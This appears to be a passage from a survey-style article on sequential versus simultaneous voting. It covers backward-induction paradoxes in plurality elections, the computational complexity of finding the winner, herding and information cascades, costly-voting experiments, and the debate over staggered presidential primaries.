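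The US Senate calls the roll alphabetically, so researchers can look for this pattern in its votes. Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018), in *Backward Induction in the Wild?*, found that senators near the start of the alphabet were less likely to vote with the majority of their own party than those near the end. They fitted a model in which senators think ahead and free-ride on colleagues, and concluded that this behaviour was an important part of how senators vote. They rejected two other explanations, that senators were learning from earlier votes and that they were selling their own.

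The pattern does not seem to be widespread. In *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?*, Zelizer (2025) found no evidence of it in recent sessions of the Senate, in the House of Representatives or in three state legislatures.

Legislators can often change their votes before the result is final. This is also a problem for the theory, because an early "no" puts pressure on colleagues only if it is hard to take back. Groseclose and Milyo (2013), in *Sincere versus sophisticated voting when legislators vote sequentially*, describe an earlier model of theirs in which legislators care both about the policy and about how they themselves vote. If they can change their votes after seeing the others, the only possible equilibrium is one in which they all ignore their policy preferences and vote as if their own vote made no difference.

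### Three candidates in a cycle

With three candidates, the order and the strength of preferences can affect who wins. Desmedt and Elkind show this with a three-voter cycle in which voter 1 ranks A over B over C, voter 2 ranks B over C over A, and voter 3 ranks C over A over B.

The three voters are lazy, and a lottery breaks ties. Each voter is also "centrist", meaning they would rather have their second choice for certain than an even chance of their first or last. For example, a centrist voter could have utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for their first, second and last choices.

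By the earlier conditions for lazy voters, simultaneous voting has no pure equilibrium here. The only possible one is a three-way tie, but each voter would change their vote to elect their second choice.

If they vote in turn, voter 1 can predict what will follow each ballot:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | C wins |
| B | B | Abstains | B wins |
| C | Abstains | Abstains | C wins |
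| Abstains | B | C | B and C tie |

The first row shows why voter 1 can't get A. If voter 1 voted for A and voter 2 voted for B, voter 3 would elect A rather than accept a three-way tie. Since A is voter 2's last choice, voter 2 votes for C instead, and voter 3 willingly does the same, so C wins. Voter 1 therefore does best to vote for B. B is voter 2's first choice, so voter 2 also votes for it, and B wins.

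The first voter's second choice also wins in the other five orders. For example, C wins if the order is 2, 3, 1, and A wins if it is 3, 1, 2. Desmedt and Elkind's paper lists these two results the other way round. Going first therefore helps a voter here, but not enough to get them their favourite.

The result changes if all three voters would rather have a lottery between their first and last choices than their second choice, as they would with utilities of 3, 1 and 0. Each then votes for their favourite, and the election ends in a three-way tie.

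### How a Condorcet winner can lose

Voting in turn does not always elect the Condorcet winner, even when there is one. Desmedt and Elkind give an example with seven lazy voters, each of whom prefers an even chance of their first or last choice to a certain win for their second:

| Voters, in order | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, C, B |
| 4 and 5 | B, C, A |
| 6 and 7 | C, B, A |

Candidate C would beat A by 4 to 3 and B by 5 to 2 in head-to-head votes. But the election ends in a tie between A and B, so C cannot win.

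If the first three voters vote for A, as might seem natural, voters 4 and 5 vote for B. C can then get only two votes, so the last two voters also vote for B. B wins 4 to 3, the worst possible result for the first three voters.

Voter 1 can do better by abstaining, which leaves A with two votes. If voters 4 and 5 then both vote for B, the last two voters will vote for C and create a three-way tie. Voters 4 and 5 prefer a tie between A and B, which they can get if one of them votes for A and the other for B. A then has three votes, so C can no longer win or tie, and the last two voters have to vote for B to stop A from winning outright. A and B finish with three votes each.

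Voter 1 helped A by not voting for A, and a voter who ranks A last voted for A. Voting for one's last choice is weakly dominated in a simultaneous plurality election, but it can help when people vote one after another because it affects how later voters vote.

For the same reason, a vote for a candidate can hurt that candidate. In another of Desmedt and Elkind's examples, voters 1 to 4 have the rankings ACB, BCA, BCA and CAB, respectively. All are centrist except voter 3. In equilibrium, voter 1 votes for A, voter 2 abstains, and voters 3 and 4 vote for C, who wins. If voter 1 voted for C instead, voters 2 and 3 would vote for B, and C would only tie with B. Voter 1's vote for A helps C because voters 2 and 3 both rank A last and have to support C to stop A.

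### A winner whom nearly everyone dislikes

These examples are small and depend on close contests, but Xia and Conitzer show that the result can be bad with any number of voters from five up. Their theorem covers all rules that elect a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, including plurality, ranked-choice voting and every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. Under any such rule, some sets of preferences produce a winner whom all but two voters rank last or second to last, and who loses all but one two-way comparison.

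In their model, nobody has to abstain and the rule always selects a single winner. Here is the construction for seven voters and four candidates:

| Voters, in order | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | y, z, w, x |
| 3 and 4 | w, x, y, z |
| 5, 6 and 7 | x, y, z, w |

The winner is w, although five of the seven voters rank w in their bottom two, and both y and z beat w by 5 to 2 in head-to-head comparisons.

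The proof uses a fact about majorities. Take any group of more than half the voters and any candidate c. Suppose that whenever a member of the group prefers some candidate to c, every member who votes earlier also prefers that candidate to c. Then the first member to vote can secure either c or a candidate they like better.

To see why, suppose that all members but the last have put c first on their ballots. The last member can elect c by doing the same, and will vote differently only to get a result they prefer. Now suppose the last two members have yet to vote and the rest have put c first. If the second-to-last member also puts c first, the winner will be either c or a candidate the last member prefers to c. By assumption, the second-to-last member prefers that candidate to c too. The same argument applies to each earlier member, back to the first. The ballots of people outside the group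 don't matter, because the group is a majority.

Applying this fact twice leaves only one possible winner:

- **Candidate x can't win.** Voters 1 to 4 are a majority and all prefer w to x. Voters 1 and 2 prefer only y and z to w, and voters 3 and 4 prefer nobody to w. So voter 1 can secure w or better, which excludes x.
- **Candidates y and z can't win.** Voters 3 to 7 are a majority and all prefer x to y and z. Voters 3 and 4 prefer only w to x, and the last three prefer nobody to x. So voter 3 can secure x or better, which excludes y and z.

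Voters 1 and 2 would like to elect y or z, but they know the later voters won't let them. They can only choose between w and x, and they rank x last.

The same construction works for larger elections. With 101 voters, the three groups have 49, 2 and 50 members, and any extra candidates go beside y and z in everyone's ranking. With 20 candidates, 99 of the 101 voters rank the winner 19th or 20th, and 18 of the other 19 candidates would each beat the winner head-to-head by 99 to 2.

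For other rules, the theorem depends on how many voters a group needs to elect any candidate it likes. If it needs half the electorate, rounded down, plus q more voters, then the winner can be ranked in the bottom two by all but 2q voters. That winner is guaranteed to lose all but one of its two-way comparisons only if q is less than a quarter of the electorate.

### How often does voting in turn go wrong?

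The theorem shows only that such preferences exist. To find out how voting in turn performs on average, Xia and Conitzer ran simulations comparing its results with those of sincere voting under plurality and negative voting (Xia 2011, *Computational Voting Theory*). For each combination of rule, number of voters and number of candidates, they generated 25,000 elections in which every ranking was equally likely.

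On average, slightly more voters preferred the backward-induction outcome to the sincere winner than preferred the sincere winner. This gap grew with the number of candidates and generally shrank with the number of voters. The two outcomes were also the same less often when there were more candidates. With more voters, they matched less often under plurality but more often under negative voting.

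So terrible winners like w are probably not typical, at least when preferences are random. The comparison used sincere voting as its benchmark, so it does not show that voting in turn is better than strategic simultaneous voting. Under plurality, sincere voting is a fairly weak benchmark because it can elect a Condorcet loser. Counting how many voters prefer each winner also ignores how strongly they prefer it.

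### How small can a bad example be?

In *Paradoxes in Sequential Voting*, Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz (2019) looked for the smallest number of candidates that can produce a bad result. They studied plurality and approval voting, each with ties broken either by a fixed order or at random. For random tie-breaking, they assumed that voters care first about the chance of getting their favourite, then about the chance of getting their second choice, and so on.

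With two candidates, the majority's choice always wins. With three, all four systems can reject a Condorcet winner, and all four can elect a Condorcet loser. One of their examples needs only four voters under plurality. Ties go to C first, then B, then A:

| Voter, in order | Ranking | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, A, B | B |
| 2 | A, C, B | C |
| 3 | A, C, B | C |
| 4 | B, A, C | B |

Candidate A is the Condorcet winner, beating each opponent by 3 to 1, but C wins a 2–2 tie with B.

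Voter 1 gets their favourite, C, elected by voting for their last choice, B. Voters 2 and 3 then can't elect A, because voter 4 would vote for B and B would win a 2–2 tie with A. They settle for C, which they prefer to B. If voter 1 had voted for C, voters 2 and 3 would have voted for A, and A would have won.

Under plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order, sequential voting can elect a Condorcet loser with only six voters. In Babichenko and colleagues' example, the first three voters all vote for C, although only one of them ranks C first. The other two each fear that abandoning C would elect their own last choice. The last three voters all rank C last, but they can at most force a 3–3 tie, which C wins.

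A third kind of bad result occurs when a candidate wins even though every voter prefers the same other candidate. With three candidates, this can happen only under plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order. Lotteries prevent it because if everyone prefers A to C, every voter ranks either A or B first. C therefore cannot win, since either more than half the voters share a favourite, who wins, or the voters are evenly split and A and B tie.

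With four candidates, the problem can arise in all four systems. In the known examples where a lottery breaks ties, the unanimously rejected candidate only ties for first place, and Babichenko and colleagues leave open whether such a candidate can win outright. Plurality can produce even worse results when ties are broken in a fixed order. Babichenko and colleagues report that Conitzer and Xia found such elections, with any number of candidates, in which every voter prefers all but one of the other candidates to the winner.

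### Is the order of voting to blame?

The simplest example of a unanimously rejected winner has two voters. Voter 1 ranks A over C over B, and voter 2 ranks B over A over C. Ties again go to C first, then B, then A. Both voters prefer A to the winner, C.

If voter 1 votes for A, voter 2 will vote for B, who wins the tie. B winning is voter 1's worst result, so voter 1 votes for C instead. Voter 2 then can't stop C, because C wins any tie.

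This looks like a failure of voting in turn, but it isn't. If the two vote simultaneously, the winners for the nine possible pairs of ballots are:

| | Voter 2 votes A | Voter 2 votes B | Voter 2 votes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1 votes A** | A | B | C |
| **Voter 1 votes B** | B | B | C |
| **Voter 1 votes C** | C | C | C |

The only pure equilibria are in the bottom row, where voter 1 votes for C and voter 2 votes for B or C. In the bottom-left cell, voter 1 would switch to A. In each cell of the top two rows, one of the voters can do better by switching. Voter 2 switches to B if A or C is winning, and voter 1 switches away from B if B is winning. Allowing abstention adds no equilibria.

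C therefore wins in every pure equilibrium, whether or not voter 2 can see voter 1's ballot. The tie-breaking rule causes this outcome. If a lottery broke ties and voters cared most about their chance of getting their favourite, as Babichenko and colleagues assume, A and B would tie.

The order does matter in the four-voter example. If those voters vote simultaneously and sincerely, A wins with two votes to one each for B and C. Voter 1 could elect B by switching, and voter 4 could elect C, but each would get their last choice. No other voter wants to switch either, so this is an equilibrium, and it elects the Condorcet winner. Simultaneous voting also has equilibria that elect B or C, such as those where everyone votes for the same candidate. Voting in turn rules out the sincere equilibrium along with some of those that elect B or C, because voter 1 can now change how voters 2 and 3 vote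 by voting for B.

The seven-voter example with w, x, y and z is a milder case, because w could also win a simultaneous plurality election. Any of the other three could win that election too, so voting in turn makes the result predictable, but it doesn't ensure that the result is good.

### How hard is it to find the winner?

Backward induction is simple in principle, but the number of possible ballot sequences grows exponentially with the number of voters. With 20 voters, three candidates and the option to abstain, there are 4²⁰ sequences, or about a trillion.

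The calculation is much shorter if voters care only about the result, because it doesn't matter who cast which earlier vote. A voter needs to know only the current count and who is still to vote. The same election has only 10,626 combinations of a turn and a count, including the final counts. Desmedt and Elkind's method and Xia and Conitzer's both use this shortcut, and both are fast when the number of candidates is small and fixed. With 20 voters and 20 candidates, however, there are about 138 billion combinations.

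Finding the winner in the general case belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It belongs to this class because the computer can explore one sequence of ballots at a time and reuse the memory. The hardest problems in PSPACE, called PSPACE-complete, are at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder.

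In 2010, Desmedt and Elkind suspected that finding the plurality winner was this hard, but could not even prove that it was NP-hard. Xia and Conitzer made a similar conjecture for plurality and other common rules. Unlike in simultaneous voting, there is no obvious quick way even to check a proposed list of equilibrium ballots, because finding out whether the first voter could do better with another ballot requires working out how everyone else would respond.

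Elkind (2026) proved part of the conjecture in *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention*, showing that the problem is PSPACE-complete if each voter may vote only for one of their top few candidates, with a limit that can differ between voters. Elkind credits the construction in the proof to Astra, an AI model.

The construction turns a logical formula into an election. The formula might ask whether there is a value of p such that, for every value of q, a list of conditions holds. The election works as follows:

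- **Each variable has a voter.** Voting makes the variable true, and abstaining makes it false. Voters for "there is" variables want all the conditions to hold, while voters for "for every" variables want at least one to fail.
- **Each condition has a voter, who votes next.** If all the conditions hold, each of these voters supports their own candidate. If a condition fails, its voter would rather elect a candidate called f.
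- **A final group limits the possible results.** If f already has a vote, or another candidate has at least two, this group makes sure that f wins alone. Otherwise, its members create a large tie in which f and many other candidates have one vote each.

The election ends in the large tie if the formula is true, and f wins if it is false. Finding the winner is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a formula is true, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

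The original conjecture concerns elections in which everyone can vote for any candidate, and it was still open as of September 2026. Elkind strongly believes that this version is just as hard, but expects the proof to be less elegant.

Primaries combine simultaneous and sequential voting. In the model in *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov, 2026), each party chooses a nominee by plurality, and the nominees then compete in a general election. Voters vote simultaneously within each primary, so a series of primaries is voting in stages.

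Such elections may have no pure equilibrium. In one example, the first party chooses between candidates 1 and 3, and the second between candidates 2 and 4. The general election has four voters with these rankings:

- 1, 2, 3, 4
- 2, 3, 4, 1
- 3, 4, 1, 2
- 4, 1, 2, 3

Candidate 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1, each by three votes to one. Suppose one party has candidates 1 and 3, the other has 2 and 4, and each party has one strategic voter who controls its primary and wants the party to win. If the primaries take place at the same time, the game is matching pennies, because the losing party would always rather have chosen its other candidate. If they take place in turn, the second party knows the first party's nominee and can always choose a candidate who wins.

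Cleveland and colleagues prove that when all primaries are held at once, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is harder than any NP-complete problem, under standard assumptions. It requires deciding whether there is a list of strategies from which no voter can gain by changing their own. If primaries are held in turn and voters see each result before the next, deciding whether a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete when the number of primaries can grow. But when individual voters vote one after another, such an equilibrium always exists, and only the winner is hard to determine.

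These hardness results concern the worst case as elections grow. A committee choosing among three candidates could compute the backward-induction outcome on a laptop, although its members might struggle to work it out in their heads.

### Simultaneous voting and voting in turn compared

The table compares plurality elections with at least three voters. "Free voting" means that voters lose nothing by taking part. The last two columns assume lazy voters and ties broken by lot, as Desmedt and Elkind do.

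| | Simultaneous, free voting | Simultaneous, lazy voters | In turn, lazy voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pure equilibrium? | Always | Rarely in large electorates | Always |
| Is there only one possible result? | No, any candidate can win | Not always | Yes, if nobody is indifferent between results |
| Do people vote sincerely? | Not always | Not always, but nobody votes for their last choice | Always with two candidates; with three or more, some may vote for their last choice |
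| Does the Condorcet winner win? | Not always | Not always | Always with two candidates, but not with three or more |
| If all voters have the same favourite, does that candidate win? | Not always | Not always | Always |

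## Does voting order matter when each voter holds private information?

When voters have private information and vote in turn, an early ballot can reveal some of what that voter knows, and later voters can use it. But if later voters copy the first few ballots, the group loses whatever those later voters knew.

Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, found that with two candidates, voters who vote one after another can behave exactly as they would if they all voted simultaneously.

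### Why a voter can ignore earlier ballots

Dekel and Piccione assume that voters are identical before they receive their evidence, so nobody's evidence is known to be more reliable than anyone else's. If the simultaneous election has an equilibrium in which all voters use the same rule to choose a ballot, and their choice depends on their evidence, then that rule is also an equilibrium when they vote one at a time, in groups or in any other order.

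The proof depends on what a pivotal voter can infer. Suppose A needs k of the n votes to win. A voter is pivotal only if exactly k − 1 of the others vote for A and n − k vote for B. In a simultaneous election, the voter therefore chooses the best vote given their own evidence and this split.

In a sequential vote, the voter sees some of the ballots first. If the split is no longer possible, the voter can't change the result, so any ballot will do. If it is still possible, the ballots already cast are part of it. The voter learns who cast them, but this doesn't help in judging the candidates, because all voters are alike and use the same rule. The ballot that was best in the simultaneous vote is therefore still best.

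Suppose five voters all want the better candidate to win, and each has evidence that is right 70% of the time. The first two vote for A, and the third has evidence for B. Together, these three pieces of evidence make A 70% likely to be better. But the third vote matters only if the last two voters both choose B. In that case the other four pieces of evidence cancel out, so the third voter should vote for B.

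Later voters in this equilibrium know more than earlier ones, but the extra knowledge never changes how they vote. Dekel and Piccione point out that any timing can therefore be an equilibrium if people can choose when to vote.

The result is stronger when a proposal needs unanimous support. A juror's vote can affect the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so each juror decides on that assumption, whether or not some have already done so. Every equilibrium of simultaneous voting with some chance of conviction therefore remains an equilibrium under any order of voting, even if the jurors differ in their evidence, standards of proof and strategies.

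### When order can help

The equivalence between simultaneous and sequential voting can fail if some voters are known to be better informed, because it then matters who cast the earlier ballots. It can also fail with three or more candidates, because a voter can then be pivotal in more than one way, and later voters can learn from early results which close race is more likely.

Even with two candidates and identical voters, voting in turn can have equilibria that simultaneous voting lacks, and some are better. In an example from Dekel and Piccione, three voters decide on a proposal that needs two votes to pass. Each voter has good or bad news about it, and the proposal is worth adopting only if all three have good news.

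Simultaneous voting can't guarantee the right decision. To pass the proposal when all the news is good, at least two people must vote for it whenever their own news is good. But those two would then pass it even if the third had bad news.

If the three voters vote in turn, the first can signal their news in reverse, by voting for the proposal on bad news and against it on good news. If the first voter votes in favour, the other two vote against. If the first voter votes against, each of the other two votes in favour only on good news. The proposal then passes only if all three have good news.

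If each voter has only two possible pieces of evidence, and nobody reverses their votes by choosing each option when their evidence favors the other, the best possible result is the same whatever the voting order. With three grades of evidence, voting one after another can produce a better result than voting simultaneously, even without reversed votes.

### Herds and bandwagons

Economists already had a model of people copying each other, which Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch developed in 1992. People choose in turn between two options, such as two new restaurants, and each cares only about their own choice. Suppose again that everyone's evidence is right 70% of the time, and that people follow their own evidence when the evidence they know of is evenly balanced. If the first two people choose A, the third should choose A too, even with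 evidence for B. That choice reveals nothing about the third person's evidence, so the fourth person faces the same situation and also chooses A, as does everyone after that, in what is called an information cascade.

An election is different because each voter's payoff depends on what later voters do. The third of the five voters above had a reason to vote for B only because the last two would follow their own evidence.

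But *Herding with Collective Preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011) shows that voters can herd even if they care only about electing the better candidate. In the paper's equilibrium, each voter supports whichever candidate looks better given the earlier votes and their own evidence. In the 70% example, a herd begins once one candidate leads by two votes. If A wins the first two votes, the third voter expects the last two to vote for A whatever their evidence. A will win anyway, so the third voter loses nothing by voting for A too. The same election also has an equilibrium in which everyone follows their own evidence.

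Less obviously, no voter has a reason to vote against their own evidence to prevent a herd. Suppose A leads by one vote and the next voter also has evidence for A. Voting for A will start a herd and hide the remaining voters' evidence. Voting for B would prevent that herd, but it could help only if it led to a victory for B when B was better. A herd for B requires a two-vote lead, and one of B's votes would be this voter's false one. The true evidence would then be evenly balanced, so even then the voter would have no reason to prefer B. Ali and Kartik prove a general version of this argument, which covers many voting rules.

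Herding wastes a lot of information in a large electorate. In the 70% example, the voters in each successive pair are both right with probability 49% and both wrong with probability 9%. Otherwise their votes cancel out, and the next pair decides. The herd therefore picks the better candidate with probability 0.49/0.58, or 84%, however many people vote. If everyone followed their own evidence instead, the majority in a large electorate would almost never be wrong, as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

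Researchers disagree about whether voters would sustain such a herd. *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing in Voting Mechanisms* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) cites work by Fey and by Jörgen Wit, who argued that the necessary beliefs are unreasonable because later voters have to ignore anyone who breaks away from the herd, even though that person may well have had evidence for doing so. Ali and Kartik note that if voters care even slightly about personally choosing the better candidate, following the herd is strictly better than leaving it. This doesn't settle what others should infer when someone leaves anyway.

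When people vote one after another, a run of identical votes can occur even if no one is following earlier voters. Dekel and Piccione describe equilibria in which some voters ignore their private information whatever the voting order. If these voters happen to vote last, they appear to be following the others, but the result is the same as under simultaneous voting.

People may also like to vote for the winner. In *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting*, Callander (2007) assumes that voters want this as well as to elect the better candidate, and finds an equilibrium in which a bandwagon is certain to start. It may take longer to start than a cascade, because each voter still has some chance of being pivotal, even in an infinite electorate. In his earlier thesis, *Voting and Electoral Competition*, Callander (2002) found that his model produced bandwagons only if voters wanted to vote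 for the winner, whereas Ali and Kartik's herds don't require this.

Callander finds that simultaneous voting is better in tight races, but that bandwagons make voting in turn better in lopsided ones.

### How a small cost of voting changes the result

Dekel and Piccione's equilibria still hold if voters may abstain for free, but Marco Battaglini showed in 2005 that even a tiny cost of voting ends the equivalence between simultaneous and sequential voting. As Battaglini and colleagues explain, a voter's choice between A and B depends only on what a pivotal vote would imply. The choice between voting and abstaining also depends on how likely the vote is to be pivotal, which earlier ballots can reveal. A voter who sees that the result is already settled should abstain to avoid the cost.

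With costly voting, simultaneous and sequential elections generally have no equilibria in common. Battaglini found that simultaneous voting should be better in large enough elections. In small groups, sequential voting can be better because it avoids unnecessary votes.

Suppose three voters share a goal, and each has private evidence that is right 75% of the time. Each gains 40 cents if the group chooses correctly and pays 2 cents to vote. In the simultaneous equilibrium, all three vote. When they vote one after another, the first person votes, the second votes only if their evidence disagrees with the first vote, and the third votes only to break a tie. The group always makes the same decision as it would if all three voted, but uses 1.75 votes on average.

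If voting costs 8 cents, each of the three voters abstains 89% of the time in the simultaneous equilibrium. In 71% of elections, nobody votes and a coin toss decides the outcome. When they vote one after another, the first two abstain and the third votes.

### Who pays for the decision?

Battaglini and colleagues tested these predictions on 69 students in groups of three. In each of 40 rounds, a computer chose one of two jars, one with three-quarters red balls and the other with three-quarters blue. Each student drew one ball from the chosen jar and then had to identify which jar it was. The groups changed after each round.

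The table's last two columns show how often groups chose the jar that their three balls jointly favoured, with a tie counted as half. The predictions come from the equilibria above.

| Cost | Timing | Votes per group: predicted | Votes per group: observed | Favoured jar chosen: predicted | Favoured jar chosen: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | Simultaneous | 3.0 | 1.8 | 100% | 80% |
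| 2 cents | In turn | 1.8 | 1.4 | 100% | 85% |
| 8 cents | Simultaneous | 0.3 | 1.0 | 59% | 73% |
| 8 cents | In turn | 1.0 | 1.2 | 81% | 77% |

Groups that voted in turn made better choices at both costs, but the differences were statistically significant only when all three balls were the same colour. After voting costs, each group that voted in turn earned about 6 cents more per round when a vote cost 2 cents. The gain of about 3 cents at the higher cost was not significant.

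Third voters understood when their votes were useless and abstained in 95% of the cases where following their evidence could not have changed the result. But they also abstained in about a third of the cases where their vote would have been decisive. There was almost no sign of herding in the sequential elections, where only 27 of 1,860 decisions were votes against the voter's own evidence. A cost of voting makes herding less attractive because someone who agrees with the leading side can abstain instead of joining it.

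At the higher cost, the theory predicts that the first voter will abstain and the third will pay to decide. But more than half of the first voters voted, and they earned about 1.9 cents less per round than the third voters. First voters also earned less at the lower cost, as the theory predicts, but only by about 0.8 cents. Voting in turn was somewhat more efficient, but it mainly benefited those who voted last.

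### What later voters learn about three candidates

Morton and Williams (1999), in *Information Asymmetries and Simultaneous versus Sequential Voting*, studied elections in which voters disagreed and didn't know which candidate was which. Each of their 250 plurality elections had 24 voters. Ten ranked x over y over z, ten ranked z over y over x, and four preferred y and were indifferent between the others. Candidate y was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first-choice supporters.

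The candidates appeared on the ballot as colours. In simultaneous elections, every voter learned the same candidate's identity. In sequential elections, 12 people learned one candidate's identity and voted first. The remaining 12 saw the results, learned a different candidate's identity and then voted.

In simultaneous elections, the candidate whose identity everyone knew had a large advantage, winning 40 of 50 outright. When people voted in two groups, the candidate known to the first group won 119 of 200. If the first group knew only x or z, y won about 20 percentage points more often than in comparable simultaneous elections, counting ties as half-wins. But when y was the known candidate, y did better under simultaneous voting.

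Morton and Williams found that later voters did learn from the earlier results, especially if they could see how each type of voter had voted. When they saw only the totals, they were more likely to vote for their last choice by mistake, and y won less often.

They also tested whether unrepresentative early voters have too much influence. Voting first helped only people who knew whom to support. When all of x's supporters were in the first group, x won more often if that group knew which candidate x was. But z, whose supporters were all in the second group, also benefited when that group knew which candidate z was.

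The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. In the sequential elections, the two groups together knew the identities of two candidates, which is enough to work out the third. Voters in the simultaneous elections knew only one. Some of y's advantage may therefore have come from the extra information rather than the order of voting.

### Should primaries take place on one day?

In American presidential primaries, voters in later states can see the results from earlier ones. Knight and Schiff (2010), in *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, used daily polls from the 2004 Democratic contest to estimate how much those results affect later voters. John Kerry did unexpectedly well in early states and took support from Howard Dean in later ones. As a result, early voters had up to five times as much influence as late voters.

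Vanderbilt University's *The momentum myth* (2019) reports that political scientist Josh Clinton found no evidence that staggered voting changed the 2016 nominations. This finding is compatible with momentum, since later voters can respond to early results without changing the nominee.

*Sequential or Simultaneous Elections?* (Hummel and Knight, 2015) compares staggered primaries with voting on one day, in a model where candidates differ only in quality. Voting on one day uses every state's information equally, while staggered voting gives too much weight to the first states. Staggered voting makes it easier for a little-known candidate to emerge, but Hummel and Knight estimate that this advantage is too small to make up for the extra weight on early states.

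Deltas, Herrera and Polborn (2015), in *Learning and Coordination in the Presidential Primary System*, reach the opposite conclusion by adding differences in policy. If everyone votes on the same day, two candidates with similar positions may split a majority and let a third with a different position win. In staggered primaries, the weaker of the two similar candidates can drop out, although early voters may eliminate the stronger one instead.

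When voters care far more about policy than quality, the outcome depends heavily on the size of the majority that supports the two similar candidates. If that majority is between half and two-thirds of the electorate, an even split can leave both candidates with fewer votes than the third. Above two-thirds, at least one of the two must beat the third candidate. Simultaneous voting in many states then elects the better of the two, while staggered voting can still eliminate that candidate early.

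To see which effect is larger, Deltas and colleagues estimated their model from Democratic primaries in 2000–2008 and Republican ones in 2000–2012, and simulated 80,000 contests with three candidates. The table shows how often the Condorcet winner won:

| Timing | Democratic estimates | Republican estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One state at a time | 85.8% | 79.7% |
| Two early states, then four groups of twelve | 83.7% | 75.2% |
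| All states at once | 51.5% | 36.8% |

Vote-splitting explains most of the gap. Under the Democratic estimates, the candidate with the distinct position won 82% of simultaneous primaries but was the Condorcet winner in only about a third of the simulations. Eliminating the wrong candidate was a much smaller problem, since the weaker of the two similar candidates won only 3.2% of staggered primaries, compared with 0.2% of simultaneous ones.

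Some of the estimates behind these simulations are very imprecise, but Deltas and colleagues found that simultaneous voting did worse than staggered voting under a wide range of values. It came close only when policy differences mattered much less than estimated. The ranking of the two staggered systems was less certain, since with some values the plan with four groups of states did slightly better than voting one state at a time.

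A more serious concern is that the model's voters choose sincerely among the candidates still running. Before a national primary, supporters of two similar candidates could use polls to decide which one to abandon, as majority voters did in the laboratory elections with Orange, Green and Blue. The simulations leave out such coordination, so they probably exaggerate the damage from voting on one day.
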